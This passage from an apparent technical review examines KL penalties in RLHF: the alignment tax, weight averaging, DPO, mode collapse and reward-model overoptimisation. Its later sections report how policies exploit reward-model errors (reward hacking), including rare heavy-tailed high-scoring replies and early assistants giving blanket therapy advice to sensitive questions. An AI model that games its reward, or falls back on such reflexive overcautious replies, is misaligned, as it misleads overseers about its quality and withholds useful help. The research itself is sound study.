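SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about passages. Some SQuADv2 questions have no answer in the passage, and DROP questions often require counting or comparing numbers. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, and BLEU measures the overlap between a translation and a human translator's version. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description.

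The PPO models had the KL penalty throughout and still lost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Adding the pretraining mix eliminated the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation, while labellers' preferences hardly changed.

Mixing in pretraining data helped less on DROP when the prompt had no worked examples. GPT-3 scored 27.53, PPO 13.08 and PPO-ptx 15.23. The SFT model scored 15.79, so training on demonstrations may have caused most of the decline before reinforcement learning began. A penalty for moving away from a supervised reference model can't restore performance already lost in supervised training.

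Not every score fell. PPO matched GPT-3 at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, scoring 94.4%, and beat it by ten points on a test of whether one statement follows from another.

Some of the tax may come from a change of style. If the target answer is "25 to 44" and a model writes "The second largest group was aged 25 to 44", the answer is right, but its F1 score is only 0.5. A model that has learned to please people asking questions might well answer in full sentences, though the worked examples in the prompt should reduce this by showing the short form. Style is unlikely to explain everything, because PPO also lost three points on HellaSwag, where the model writes nothing and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the listed continuations.

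The pretraining mix could restore a model's faults as well as its abilities. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. At 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-3 answered 31% of its questions truthfully in the basic question-and-answer format. PPO raised this to 55%, but PPO with the pretraining mix (PPO-ptx) scored 30%. At 175 billion parameters, the mix did little harm in that format, with 76% for PPO and 71% for PPO-ptx, but when the prompt also told the model to answer only if certain, the figures were 94% and 61%. Internet text contains these misconceptions, and training on it encourages the model to repeat them.

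### A stronger penalty against more pretraining text

A developer might try increasing β before settling on the mix. A higher β needs no additional data, and a policy that stays closer to its reference should keep more of its abilities. Ouyang and colleagues tested both remedies on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured the loss of ability on SQuADv2 and DROP.

They first varied γ. At 20 or above, the drops in performance on both tests disappeared. The reward on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, but only slightly at the values needed to prevent those drops, and human ratings were insensitive to the exact setting. The value they chose, 27.8, worked at all three model sizes.

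Then they set γ to zero and varied β up to 2.0, which is 100 times the default. Even at 2.0, they write, performance "never fully recovers", though it may have recovered partly. The reward also dropped sharply.

The reference in this sweep was the original GPT-3 rather than the fine-tuned model from which training started. This rules out the possibility that a strong penalty was holding the policy to a model that had already lost some ability during fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues report similar results with either reference.

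The InstructGPT paper concluded that the pretraining data was critical for maintaining the model's capabilities. Its experiment supports this, but the pretraining term differs from the KL penalty in both the text it uses and its loss. Applying a KL penalty to pretraining text would have separated the two effects.

They still kept the penalty because the pretraining mix could not replace it either. In another sweep, they left the mix on, varied β and asked people to rate the replies. The ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. At β = 0 the policy presumably exploited the reward model despite also training on internet text. At β = 2 the penalty left it little freedom to improve.

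The mix slowed the decline in benchmark scores but did not stop it. In three runs that lasted twice as long as usual, the 1.3-billion-parameter model began with better scores than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP and slowly dropped to slightly below it. The mix also made training more stable, because the two smaller models became less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run of those models diverged once the rate exceeded about 8 millionths.

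### Why the penalty can miss what the mix repairs

The penalty probably failed to protect these abilities because it applied only to customers' prompts, which seldom tested them, though no experiment in the paper isolates this explanation. In the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues classified, 46% of requests were for generating text and under 3% were for answering questions from a supplied passage. More than 96% of the data was in English, so a loss of skill at translating French would hardly have increased the penalty. Multiplying β by 100 increases the penalty for each measured nat of divergence but adds no new prompts.

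The pretraining term covers a broad sample of internet text, so when the policy becomes worse at predicting French, its loss on French pages rises regardless of what it writes for customers. The term also behaves like forward KL and pulls harder than the reverse KL penalty on text to which the policy now assigns very little probability.

This account is probably incomplete. Keeping the policy close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts should give some protection on other prompts, because the weights are shared. In the β sweep, the policy also started from the fine-tuned model, but the reference was the original GPT-3, and PPO may not have run long enough to bring the policy back to it. The result is therefore good evidence that increasing β is an unreliable way to preserve abilities, but weaker evidence that the penalty preserves none.

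### Averaging the weights instead

InstructGPT's remedy was to mix pretraining data into fine-tuning, but companies seldom publish that data, so most outside developers can't copy the remedy exactly. Lin, Lin and colleagues looked for alternatives in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023). They used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model whose pretraining data is public, so they could include InstructGPT's remedy in the comparison.

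The researchers first fine-tuned the model on chat transcripts, and then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness. For most experiments they used a simpler method than PPO. In each cycle, the policy generated 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reply to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while scores on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell.

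The remedy that worked best was to average the weights of the models from before and after this training:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

If a weight was 0.30 before training and 0.50 after, α = 0.2 gives 0.34. Developers can average the weights after training and try several values of α with almost no extra computation. For a given level of reward, averaging preserved more benchmark performance than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and training only a small set of added weights.

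Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with the two terms in InstructGPT's objective. They tried KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with PPO. A larger coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. The penalty's partial benefit fits the cautious reading of InstructGPT's sweep. Below 0.05, the policy tended to collapse before reaching its highest reward, sometimes refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence. PPO therefore also needed the penalty to train stably, and Lin and colleagues could not explore smaller coefficients properly.

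For the pretraining mix, Lin and colleagues added up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. The mix beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common-sense questions and translation. They suggest that the added text, a tiny fraction of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pretraining data, contained too few examples of some abilities. Reading comprehension is also where InstructGPT's mix did best, and the task on which Ouyang and colleagues had tuned γ. However, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in pretraining text during PPO, while Lin and colleagues did so during fine-tuning on selected replies, so the procedures weren't quite the same.

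Averaging has one plausible advantage over the KL penalty: it moves the weights back towards the old model for every prompt, including kinds absent from the training set. A penalty on changes to the weights does this too, so this is probably not the full explanation. Lin and colleagues point to features that different tasks share. In their theory, two models can rely on different clues for similar tasks, and an averaged model can use both sets. They derived this for a simple one-layer classifier, but an experiment on the full model was consistent with it. Averaging only the first 8 of its 26 layers, where tasks should have most in common, improved both the reward and the benchmark scores.

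Lin and colleagues then developed a version with a separate α for each group of layers, and tested it on Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. With an average α of 0.2, the share of replies that GPT-4 preferred to its own rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. By the formula, this model keeps only about a fifth of the change that DPO made, so it is surprising that GPT-4 preferred its replies more often. The gains are small, and they acknowledge that averaging doesn't remove the whole alignment tax.

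### Where the tax begins

Studies measure the ability lost in fine-tuning from different starting points. Ouyang and colleagues compared their final models with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, whereas Lin and colleagues compared theirs with a model already trained on chat transcripts, which leaves out any ability lost in that earlier training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) again counts all the loss since pretraining, subtracting the final model's score on general tests from the pretrained model's. A KL penalty that uses a supervised reference model can at best reduce the loss that arises after supervised training.

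That paper's remedy removes from each safety update the component that would change the loss on a set of reference data. This loss stands in for general ability, since test scores are hard to optimise. A very small step at right angles to the gradient of the loss leaves the loss unchanged, but real steps are larger, so small errors can still accumulate. The method also depends on the choice of reference data, much as the pretraining mix depends on its sample of text.

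*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps DPO's β at 0.1 and varies the human comparisons used to train models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes the loss under a variant of DPO as selective, affecting some tasks more than others. An average over many benchmarks can hide such a loss. InstructGPT's results were also uneven, with its translation score falling by a third and its sentiment classification score unchanged.

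## What the penalised objective asks for, 2022–2025

OpenAI trained InstructGPT for only 500 batches, so its results depend on both the objective and how far PPO had optimised it. Researchers can separate the two mathematically because the penalised objective has an exact optimum, the distribution that perfect training would reach. They used this optimum first to justify the KL penalty and later to criticise it.

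### The tilted distribution

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is then an average over the policy's replies:

E_π[ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r is the same as β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β E_π[ log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution, the tilted distribution:

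π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

E_π[ r ] − β KL(π || π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on the policy. Training can therefore change only the last term, and the objective is highest when that term is zero, which happens when π equals π*. Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned this optimum without deriving it, and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved it in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. Any policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π*, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out.

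Suppose the reference model gives three replies with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 × e = 0.82 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.15, gives the third row below.

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
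| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.30 |

At β = 1 the optimal policy scores log 2.15 = 0.77 on the penalised objective, and the unchanged reference model scores 0.5. A policy that always gave the third reply would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, so it would score −0.30. At β = 0.1 the same policy is almost exactly optimal.

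The optimal policy depends on the reward r and the penalty weight β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A reply with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability at any β. The formula applies to each training prompt separately, so even perfect training guarantees nothing about prompts outside the training set.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

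Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider fine-tuning without a KL penalty. Maximising the average reward then means giving all the probability to the best reply, or to the replies tied for best. Any probability on a worse reply lowers the average, so this would happen even with better exploration or a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse, and blame it on treating a language model as a policy that should choose the best action, when it is also a generative model that should produce a range of text.

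They concede that a user may want only the best output for translation or summarisation, but argue that the full distribution is still useful there because it shows how uncertain the model is, and because some methods get better answers by comparing many samples than by taking the single most probable output.

With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, in which the posterior probability is proportional to the prior probability times the likelihood of some evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and π* is the posterior. A likelihood cannot exceed one, but exp(r/β) does when r is positive. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward prevents this without changing π*. In the example at β = 1, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the likelihoods become 0.14, 0.37 and 1.

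These numbers can serve as acceptance rates. If we sample replies from the reference model and keep each with probability equal to its likelihood, the kept replies follow π* exactly. In the example, we would keep about 29% of them. This method requires no training, but it would reject almost every sample when β is small and replies are long. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead trains a network to approximate the same posterior and generate replies directly.

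In the Bayesian reading, developers decide which distribution they want and, separately, how to approximate it. The usual description combines these two decisions. A model can be bad because the target distribution was wrong or because training approximated it poorly. Increasing β changes the target, so it is not an obvious remedy for poor training.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and argue that the method works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without the penalty causes collapse, while other methods that match a target distribution work well even though they aren't reinforcement learning. This explains well why the penalised policy avoids collapse, but the reward still determines how the target differs from the original model. They acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing β. Calling exp(r/β) "evidence" doesn't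 show how much weight to give a reward model's score.

In an online discussion of the argument, several readers doubted that variety was a goal in itself. They thought a system that queries a search engine or negotiates with a person needs an optimal policy rather than a good distribution over texts, because it takes many steps and has to respond to what happens after each one. One reader added that a developer who wants ten different answers should reward difference directly, since staying close to internet text is a roundabout way to get it.

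Korbak replied that a policy of this kind is a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and that collapse onto the best action in each may well be desirable. Staying close to the original model would then be only a means to an end. Korbak suggested that for a system meant to answer questions from human knowledge, closeness to human text might be valuable in itself. The mathematics still holds, since control theorists had applied KL penalties to many-step problems from the beginning. The dispute is about whether developers should want π*, and the answer probably differs between a system that books flights and one that writes stories.

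### Choosing the target first

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman had already proposed a more direct approach in 2021. In distribution matching, developers write down the target distribution and then train the policy to match it. Their target also reweights the original model:

p(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( λ_1 φ_1(y) + λ_2 φ_2(y) + … )

Each φ is 1 if the text has a particular feature and 0 if not. The developer states how often each feature should occur, and an algorithm finds the λ values that achieve this with the least divergence from the original model. Suppose that 10% of a model's biographies mention a woman and the developer wants 50%. Then λ is log 9, or about 2.2, because multiplying the weight of those biographies by 9 raises it from 0.1 to 0.9, which equals the weight of the rest.

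Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues write that reward maximisation cannot express a target share like this one, because a reward scores one text at a time. That is true without a KL penalty, but with a penalty, a reward of 1 for mentioning a woman and a β of 1/2.2 (about 0.46) give exactly the same optimum as distribution matching. The practical difference is that distribution matching calculates λ from the desired share, while users of the penalty usually find β by trial and error.

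In training, distribution matching minimises the forward KL from target to policy, KL(p || π), whereas the penalised objective minimises the reverse KL, KL(π || π*). The forward KL is an average over samples from the target, which can't be drawn directly, so the algorithm samples from the policy and weights each text by p(y)/π(y). This gives more weight to texts that are less likely under the policy than under the target.

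To compare the approaches, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on six tasks. In two of them, every output had to contain a given word: "amazing", which occurred in about one in 10,000 of the original model's samples, or "WikiLeaks", which occurred in about one in 100,000. The other four targeted words about politics or science, or positive or negative sentiment. A model that always produces "amazing" must diverge from the original by at least log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, because the nearest such distribution is the original model restricted to texts containing the word.

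Training on reward alone quickly met the requirements but moved the policy far from the original model and made its outputs much more repetitive. Adding the KL penalty capped the divergence, but diversity still dropped and training was very unstable. Distribution matching kept the policy much closer to the original model and preserved variety both within and between texts.

Their paper describes this as avoiding "catastrophic forgetting", meaning drift from the original distribution, such as repeating one meaningless but inoffensive sentence. They measured divergence and repetition but did not test reading comprehension or translation. So the results are evidence that a KL penalty can fail to preserve variety in the kind of text being trained, but they don't show which other abilities each method preserved.

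### Direct preference optimisation

DPO, the method used to train Zephyr, starts from the formula for π*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula's logarithm and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply to the prompt, so nobody can calculate it. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of π* gives the DPO loss for a preferred reply y_c and a rejected reply y_r:

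loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with β times a log-ratio in place of each score. Training needs only a fixed set of comparisons, with no samples from the policy and no estimate of the KL divergence. The reference model remains in the denominator of both log-ratios. When training starts from the reference, both log-ratios are zero and each response has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred.

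The coefficient β determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to fit a given preference. A predicted probability of 73% that people choose y_c requires the expression inside σ to equal 1, so the two log-ratios must differ by 10 nats at β = 0.1 but by only 2 nats at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as it does with an explicit penalty.

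Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly have more influence on each update than pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they removed this weighting. With the weighting, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single requests in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Other researchers soon adapted DPO to image generators.

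DPO and the penalised objective have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model is right and the policy fits enough comparisons perfectly, but real datasets contain far fewer comparisons than that. If the preferred reply becomes half as probable as before during training and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the log-ratios are −0.69 and −2.30. The difference between them has grown to 1.61, so the loss has improved, even though both replies have lost probability to others that may not appear in the data. An explicit penalty would be measured on the policy's own samples and could detect this. If a pair has only one recorded judgement, its loss also keeps falling however wide the difference grows. Including β in the formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a DPO-trained model stays close to its reference.

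### Other divergences

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended DPO from reverse KL to several other divergences by replacing the logarithm of π/π_ref with another function of the same ratio. For forward KL, the score becomes −β π_ref/π, which falls very steeply as the policy's probability of giving a reply that the reference model would produce approaches zero.

They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on comparisons of dialogue. With reverse KL, it predicted preferences most accurately, at 67.2%, and produced the least varied text. Forward KL gave the most varied text, with about 40% more distinct word pairs, but its accuracy was only 54.3%, where guessing would get 50%. Much of this variety may have arisen because the model learned little. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two directions, scored 66.8% with slightly more variety than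 reverse KL. These results are hard to compare because the same β doesn't restrain a policy equally under different divergences.

Wang and colleagues also looked at calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Calibration got worse during training, but less so with a larger β, which is direct evidence that a stronger penalty can preserve a useful property of the original model. Their theorem, which bounds the increase in calibration error by the average of 2√(2 KL) over prompts, offers weaker support. If the KL is 0.125 nats for every prompt, the bound already equals 1, the largest error possible, so it provides no useful limit for a policy several nats from its reference.

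Training a reasoning model often raises its accuracy on the first attempt but lowers its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the field has neglected a remedy for this because it has focused on reverse KL.

### When the optimum itself is narrow

Rafailov and colleagues state the usual view that the penalty maintains diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, checked whether the optimum is diverse in the first place. They compared the probabilities of two replies under π*, where Z cancels again:

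log( π*(y_1) / π*(y_2) ) = log( π_ref(y_1) / π_ref(y_2) ) + ( r(y_1) − r(y_2) ) / β

If the reference model finds two replies equally likely, their relative probability under the policy that maximises the penalised objective depends only on β and the difference in their rewards. With a reportedly common β of 0.001, a difference of 0.1 makes the reply with the higher reward e^100, or about 3 × 10^43, times as probable. With InstructGPT's larger β of 0.02, a one-point difference still makes it e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times as probable.

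Such factors don't always concentrate all the probability on one reply. The log-probabilities of long replies can also differ by dozens of nats under the reference model, and many replies may share the highest reward. At small β, the optimum nearly eliminates any group of replies whose reward is clearly lower, unless the reference model made that group more probable by an enormous factor. The effect is more severe with a learned reward model than with a pass-or-fail check, because a learned model seldom gives two replies exactly the same score, and differences too small for any person to care about can determine which reply keeps its probability.

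Equal rewards cause a different problem. Suppose two solutions to a mathematics problem are both correct and earn a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. The reference model produces the familiar solution 15% of the time and the unusual one 1% of the time. Weakening the penalty by lowering β increases accuracy, and the optimum approaches 94% for the familiar solution and 6% for the unusual one. Their ratio stays at 15 to 1 at every β, because β affects the ratio only through the difference in rewards, which is zero here.

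When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which reply is more probable under π*. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the reply with reward 0.75 has a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the reply with reward 1 has −5.95. The two are equally probable under π* when β is 0.25/1.90 = 0.132. A larger β makes the lower-reward reply more probable, and a smaller β favours the higher-reward one. A developer who wants the model to produce both replies has to set β within a narrow range, which would be different for every pair.

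Switching the penalty to forward KL changes the optimum but doesn't guarantee variety either. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the new optimum as β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three replies with rewards 0, 1 and 2, a β of 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.94. The last reply still dominates, though less than under reverse KL, where its probability is 0.9999. They also argue that the labels "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" are misleading in this setting, because they describe how a limited model fits a target it cannot match. A flexible enough model reaches the same target by minimising either divergence.

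In their simplest experiment, they asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random number that was either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. In most of these runs that answer was 1, which the original model was more likely to give.

The formula does not predict this collapse. When rewards are equal, the optimum keeps both answers in their original ratio, yet a run ended with only 2s, the answer the original model preferred less. The training process must have contributed, probably because a chance excess of one answer in a batch reinforces itself and a weak reverse KL penalty does little to restore the other. A better target would not necessarily prevent this, and a better optimiser would still produce narrow results if the target itself were narrow.

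Their remedy adjusts the rewards. It takes all replies in a batch that score above a threshold, finds the one most probable under the reference model, z, and gives every other good reply y the reward

r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

For the two correct solutions above, at β = 0.01, the unusual one receives an extra reward of 0.01 × log 15 = 0.027, which is enough to make both equally probable at the optimum. In the random-number task, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often while still following the required format.

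The results were less clear on open-ended chat requests with a learned reward model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 for the original model and 3.88 for the unmodified method. With the adjustment, it rose to 4.14 using a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 using forward KL. The improvement with reverse KL is about the size of the statistical error. On a measure of variety in meaning, the original model scored highest in every case. Scores from a second reward model, not used in training, did improve.

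The adjustment has a drawback that could not show up in the random-number task. Subtracting the KL penalty from the adjusted reward cancels the two π_ref(y) terms, so for replies above the threshold only a bonus for variety remains. A strange reply that the reward model wrongly scores highly is then no longer at a disadvantage for being improbable under the reference model. The adjustment is therefore safest where a program can check the answer.

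*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also changes the reward, dividing it by the outcome's current probability under the policy so that a rare success gets a larger reward than a common one. Without a KL penalty, the probabilities become proportional to the original rewards, which gives 0, 1/3 and 2/3 in the example with three replies. Adding the penalty moves these probabilities towards those of the reference model, and developers no longer need to tune β just to prevent collapse.

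## How far the penalty limits overoptimisation of the reward model, 2022–2026

The tilted distribution is the best policy only if the reward is right. When Stiennon and colleagues lowered β too far, the reward model's predictions kept rising while people's ratings fell, a problem called reward overoptimisation. It occurs because training favours outputs that the reward model scores too highly, and the model makes more of these errors on text unlike its training data.

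The KL penalty guards against overoptimisation indirectly, by using distance from the reference model as a rough measure of how far to trust the reward model's score. The measure is rough because it depends only on how probable the policy's text is under the reference model, and the reward model may score an improbable reply correctly or a probable one wrongly.

### Reward and the square root of KL

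In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained chat assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. They noticed that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so going from 4 to 16 nats about doubled the gain.

They explained this by assuming that training changes the policy only slightly. Suppose the reference model uses two opening sentences equally often, and the first earns one point more. A policy that chooses the first 55% of the time gains 0.05 points and diverges by 0.005 nats. At 60% it gains 0.10 points and diverges by 0.020 nats. Doubling the change doubles the reward gain but quadruples the divergence. KL is at its minimum when the two models are identical, so it grows with the square of a small change. The reward is not at a maximum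 there, so it grows in proportion to the change.

The square-root relation can also hold for large changes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the sum of the forward and reverse KL determines the tilted distribution's gain in reward. By the formula for that distribution, the gain is β times this sum. If the rewards of the reference model's replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two divergences are equal and the gain is exactly σ√(2 KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that no algorithm can exceed this kind of limit when the rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. At a KL of 8 nats, the gain is at most four standard deviations. The same limit applies to true quality if its tails are as light, so it can't be used to predict when score and quality will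 diverge.

To find the point at which overoptimisation begins, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They trained policies against one model and checked them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models were more robust.

Overoptimisation affected some requests more than others. Some early policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. On harmful requests, the policy's scores had reached the upper end of the range in the reward model's training data, while on ordinary requests they were well inside it. A KL divergence averaged over all prompts doesn't show this difference.

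Bai and colleagues set β to only 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than a tenth of a point, and they thought it might be unnecessary. Fine-tuning still tended to improve the larger models' results on standard language tests, though it worsened the smaller models' results. Such a weak penalty is very unlikely to have preserved the larger models' abilities.

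### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

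With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to each setup. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and then falls. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked at a higher value and a larger d.

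For best-of-n sampling, Stiennon and colleagues' formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives a divergence of 1.84 nats at n = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound. If the reference model has only two possible replies, each with probability 0.5, always choosing the better one gives a divergence of only 0.69 nats. For long replies, which seldom repeat, the bound is usually close. Gao and colleagues chose their own best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

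One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The right answer, a sponge, first appeared in their sample at n = 10, where the proxy scored it 0.23 and the gold model 0.48. At n = 100, the reply with the highest proxy score was about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored 0.90 and the gold model −0.34. The gold score recovered at larger n. Results for individual questions are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

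Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extrapolation. For example, a proxy might learn from its data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain in the score would be a gain in quality, so quality would never drop as the score rose.

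The gold model limits these results because it is a neural network with the same basic design as the proxies, and may share mistakes with them that people would notice. The setup also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

### The penalty against early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with several KL coefficients, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. A larger coefficient made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping an unpenalised run early.

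The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score, so it widened the gap between the two. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they set β to zero in all their other experiments. They kept PPO's clipping, which also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point.

If this holds generally, the penalty is a way to choose a stopping point. That is still useful, because a run that settles at 10 nats is easier to manage than one that passes through 10 nats on its way to 100. But a developer needs some outside measure of quality to know whether 10 nats is too far.

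The right distance also varies with the method, as Stiennon and colleagues' comparison of PPO with best-of-n had suggested, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that the right distance varied with the model as well. The paper tested training with an entropy bonus and no reference model on the open Pythia models. The 2.8-billion-parameter version overoptimised severely at divergences where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion versions did not immediately collapse. Well-tuned training with a KL penalty remained stable. This agrees with Ziegler and colleagues' finding that an entropy bonus cannot replace the whole penalty.

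Other researchers have reproduced the rise and fall. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found it under PPO with a different family of models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences are the measure of quality. Overoptimisation therefore occurs even in methods that have no separate reward model.

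The most recent retest, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The authors asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, their theory puts the largest possible gain at roughly

σ √( 2 min(K, log M) )

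if the comparisons are relevant to most prompts. The useful divergence is therefore about log M nats, which is 6.4 for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data only doubles it.

The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, but the gold model's scores were only approximately normal. In the experiments, the highest gold score still grew with the square root of log M, and the fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and reweighted samples, so their results confirm the general pattern but not the comparison between the penalty and early stopping, which can only be tested by training a policy.

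### Rare replies with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty can guarantee in principle. It treats the reward model's score as true quality plus an error. What the penalty can guarantee depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rare. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the reference model's replies score above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, and that these scores are entirely reward-model error. One reply in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that copied the reference model 99% of the time and gave one of these rare replies the other 1% would raise its average score by at least 10 points. The rare replies would become 10 million times as probable, which adds 0.01 × ln(10,000,000) = 0.16 nats to the KL divergence. The other replies become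 slightly less probable, which reduces the total to 0.15 nats.

The policy can raise the average score with even less divergence by choosing rarer replies. If one in every 100,000 of its replies scores above a million, the average again rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Users would almost always see the reference model's ordinary replies, so true quality would hardly change. With an exponential tail, where a score above t has probability e^(−t), both policies would diverge from the reference model by about 10 nats.

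Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The normalising sum Z of the tilted distribution is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum. The theorem holds even if the error depends on quality. It proves only that such policies exist, and training might never find one.

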